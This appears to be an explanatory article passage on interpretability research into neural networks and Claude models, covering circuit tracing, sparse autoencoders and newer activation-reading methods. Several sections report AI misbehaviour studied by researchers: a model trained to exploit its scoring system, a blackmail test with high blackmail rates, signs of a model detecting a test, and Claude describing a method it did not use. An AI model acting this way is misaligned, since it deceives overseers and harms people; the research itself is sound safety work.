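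The researchers set the models 20 simple tasks and, for each task, deleted units until only the necessary ones remained. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which closes quoted text with the matching single or double quotation mark, has 12 parts joined by 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, and another registers which kind of mark opened it. An attention head uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's output to where the closing mark belongs.

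Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause these mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Because nobody had looked for this error before, predicting it correctly is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a neat diagram would be.

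Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the best systems. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size but found that the deleting procedure can produce a circuit the full model doesn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task of following a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when", and the procedure still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. Drori blames the procedure and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

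*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids that procedure by examining weights one at a time. It finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights make sense individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Watching a network form

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, thinks most of her colleagues look at networks too late. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts a biologist's saying: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". (Stochastic gradient descent applies the update rule to a small random batch of examples at a time.) Like Hinton, Saphra compares training to evolution, but she uses the comparison to argue that researchers should study how a network develops, because a network, like an organism, can carry parts that once mattered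 and no longer do.

Her example comes from image recognition, where individual units often respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers stop such units from forming during training, even though anyone inspecting a finished network would assume that it needs them. Finding a beak detector in a trained network would therefore not prove that the network relies on it to recognise birds.

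The adding network memorised its examples within about 1,400 passes through the data but did badly on new sums until around pass 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network using only the five frequencies that the final one relied on, and found that the circuit had been growing since soon after the memorising finished. The late jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

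They could do this only because they already knew the final mechanism, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still says researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely in studies of grokking. Saphra says companies rarely share versions of large commercial models from partway through training, and researchers even more rarely see more than one training run.

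### Why larger networks may be harder

Modular addition is an unusually easy test. Researchers can check all 12,769 possible inputs, and mathematicians worked out the theory of the task long ago, so Nanda could recognise the trigonometry in the weights. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to summarise a contract. A single formula can replace most of a layer because modular addition, unlike Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons, follows one rule.

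Labour is another obstacle. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they worked through by hand, which they had picked because they looked simple. They expect complicated behaviour in more capable models to involve enormous circuits, which people might need other AI systems to interpret. They also accept that such models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", in which case faster interpreters wouldn't help.

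## Studies of working chatbots: how much can be explained

About a year and a half after Hinton's interview, researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a long study of how one of the company's chatbots gets its answers. Its introduction makes nearly the same comparison as Hinton. Simple training algorithms designed by people produce complicated mechanisms inside language models, just as evolution produces intricate organisms by following straightforward principles. The researchers add that those mechanisms are mostly unknown.

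They then explain a few of them. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, so the results give some idea of what "roughly" and "exactly" mean for a product that people were using.

### From a prompt to a diagram

Examining a language model's units one at a time explains little, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this problem that produces an "attribution graph".

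Researchers start by building a more readable substitute for part of the model. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information from one word to another, and layers of units that process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the output of those layers, using 30 million features in place of the original units. The training penalised both inaccurate copying and having many features active at once, so only about 235 of the 30 million are active at a typical word. To find out what a feature stands for, they look at the passages that activate it.

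Next they choose a prompt, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". They add a correction wherever the substitute's numbers differ from Claude's on this prompt and copy Claude's attention unchanged. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as Claude, though it may compute it differently.

A link between features works like an ordinary connection, contributing the first feature's activation times the link's weight. With attention held fixed, these contributions add up, and researchers can trace the largest ones back from the answer to the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. After a program removes the unimportant ones, hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links often remain, and somebody has to group the features by hand under labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

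In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to favour "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph comes from a copy of Claude, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself, and the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

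### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude adds 36 and 59 by doing two calculations in parallel. One estimates the total: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits: a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

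The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs something like it. A feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than a threshold. A feature that detected a total of 5 directly from the two numbers would have to respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The wrong pairs use the same four inputs as the right ones, so if both right pairs exceed the threshold, at least one wrong pair must exceed it too. Table entries avoid this problem by adding an intermediate step. Nobody put that step into Claude, but people can explain why it is there, just as the builder of Hinton's bird detector could explain a negative weight.

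The intervention tests mostly support this account. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Claude confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers.

The same 6-and-9 feature was also active in text that contained no arithmetic problem, a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They don't know how the model detects that a reference calls for addition.

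When asked how it had reached 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The researchers drew a graph for this longer conversation too. It showed the same features behind the 95 and no sign that Claude had used the method it described. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do sums through training that gave it no such guide. A user who asks Claude for its working will therefore get a fluent explanation of a correct method that Claude did not use.

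### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these the method captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers can usually see the overall picture for a prompt after an hour or two, though follow-up tests can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that prompts of only tens of words take a few hours of work, while chatbots that reason at length before answering produce thousands of words.

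The unexplained part of the computation is harder to measure. The substitute copies the output of Claude's layers with an error of 21.7%, where zero is a perfect copy. This figure leaves out attention and everything people lose when they group and label features, and a good copy may still work differently from the original, so the figure doesn't mean researchers can explain the other 78.3% of Claude. Errors also build up from layer to layer. In a smaller test model, the substitute's error was only about 11.5%, but when it ran without corrections, it chose the same next word as the original only half the time on a test that excluded the easiest words.

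The graphs don't explain attention, which can be the part of the computation that matters. Claude correctly picked option B, 1945, when asked which year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. In another case, Claude refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was correction, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

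A partial explanation can still account for behavior that puzzles users. Chatbots often decline to answer questions about obscure people but make things up about better-known ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Features connected with knowing the answer were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

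Lindsey and colleagues found that activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan, and many of their interventions had to be much stronger than the activations that occur naturally. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say that someone using the method to check a model for dangerous reasoning would have a very significant chance of missing it.

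### Why sparse autoencoders disappointed

The substitute in these studies is related to the sparse autoencoder, the leading tool of 2023 and 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a mixture of a few features from a very long list, then rebuilds the activations from that mixture. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it had identified how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude Sonnet, and said the discovery could one day help make AI safer.

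The features in such lists are often at the wrong level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, because their network had split "say 'during'" into many narrower features. A specific feature can also be active in place of a general one, so that the general feature covers, for example, American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Shorter lists tend to have more general features but capture less of the model.

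Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues misread several features when they relied on example texts alone, even with addition, where researchers can check a feature against every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They wonder how much worse their labels must be for the dozens of slightly different kinds of refusal.

A more practical test of features is whether they help someone find out what is wrong with a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes because this supposedly raised its score. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent could see features for individual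 quirks, such as adding chocolate, but not for the motive that connected them, and its success rate didn't reliably improve. In earlier work a sparse autoencoder had helped, but only after it was trained on the same documents as the model, so it may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search those documents.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which are much simpler detectors that researchers train on labelled examples. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Later that year, it shifted its goal from reverse-engineering whole models to solving narrower safety problems on which it could measure progress.

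*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by nearly thirty researchers including Nanda, Batson and Lindsey, concluded that the field's methods needed conceptual and practical improvements before they could deliver many of the benefits people hoped for.

### Turning activations into sentences

Attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders produce complicated output that takes skill to interpret. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a method that produces readable text instead. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

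That goal doesn't require readable English, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on descriptions written by another Claude model, which had read passages of text and guessed what a language model would use to predict the next words. The finished systems account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

One experiment used a couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had also studied. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The text produced from the activation at the line break, before the second line began, mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's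 activation. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the failures were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". That success rate is still good evidence that the text reflected something the model used.

The method also helped researchers find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found them. A rough idea of what was going on inside the network was enough to identify the fault in the data.

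Their results also bear on the blackmail test that Salvaggio discussed. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing to suggest that it suspected a test, but the text produced from its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check directly whether the model believed this. But across a range of tests, signs of suspicion in these texts became more common when researchers pushed the activations towards suspicion, and tended to become rarer when they made the scenarios more realistic. These results do not explain the 84% blackmail rate in the older Opus 4.

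The texts often contain false details. One set wrongly described a passage on Korean history as mentioning a particular chronicle. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur over several words are more reliable than those that appear once. The network that writes the texts is itself a black box, so nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence. The texts can indicate that the word "rabbit" is coming, but they can't show how the model found a word to rhyme with "grab it".

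### The words a model is ready to say

A second method from 2026, the Jacobian lens, uses the mathematics of backpropagation to compute how a small change in an activation, rather than a weight, would alter the model's chances of producing each word, immediately or later in the text. Averaging over a thousand prompts separates the words an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from those it makes more likely only in a particular context. The method produces a ranked list of words for any activation at any layer.

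Anthropic's researchers describe the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lists for the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that needed an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

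The list might have encoded the answer, "8", along with "spider". To rule this out, the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answers did, which fits a model that identifies the animal before it determines the number of legs.

Claude does other processing without these words. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and, among the words the lens found, replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The words the lens finds matter for some tasks and hardly at all for others, and the researchers can't yet predict which tasks depend on them.

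These components never account for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. The lens can only name concepts that are single entries in the model's vocabulary, and a list containing "spider" and "legs" doesn't show how the model relates the two or how either concept got onto the list. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. The researchers claim a similarity of function and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

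### Hinton's comparison with the brain

Hinton claims that people know no more about a complicated network than about a brain, and Anthropic has made a similar comparison. Its undated information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*, states that nobody understands how large language models work and that neuroscientists are far from understanding how the brain works.

The comparison fails as a claim about what people can find out because, as Lillicrap and Kording argued, researchers can run any experiment they like on a network. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The Jacobian lens researchers changed one concept in an activation, left the rest alone, and ran the same prompt again. Neuroscientists cannot replace one concept with another in a volunteer's brain, such as Texas with California, or return the volunteer to exactly the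 same state for another try. With this access to the network, researchers have produced explanations for a few short prompts and used them to predict correctly what the model would do after a change.

Hinton's comparison is more accurate as a description of how much people can explain. Researchers have every number in the network, but the best-known method of 2025 didn't give them a satisfying explanation for about three in four prompts. Newer methods reveal more of what a model represents but give less detail about how it computes. Even for the sum of 36 and 59, where researchers can explain why the model needs an addition table, they can't explain why one test gave 91.

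How far people can use these advantages also depends on who they are. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that one of their experiments on Opus 4.6 doesn't seem to work through the public version of the service. Outsiders can study models whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of them. Anthropic also invited outsiders, including Dehaene, Naccache and Neel Nanda, to comment on the Jacobian lens, and Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.
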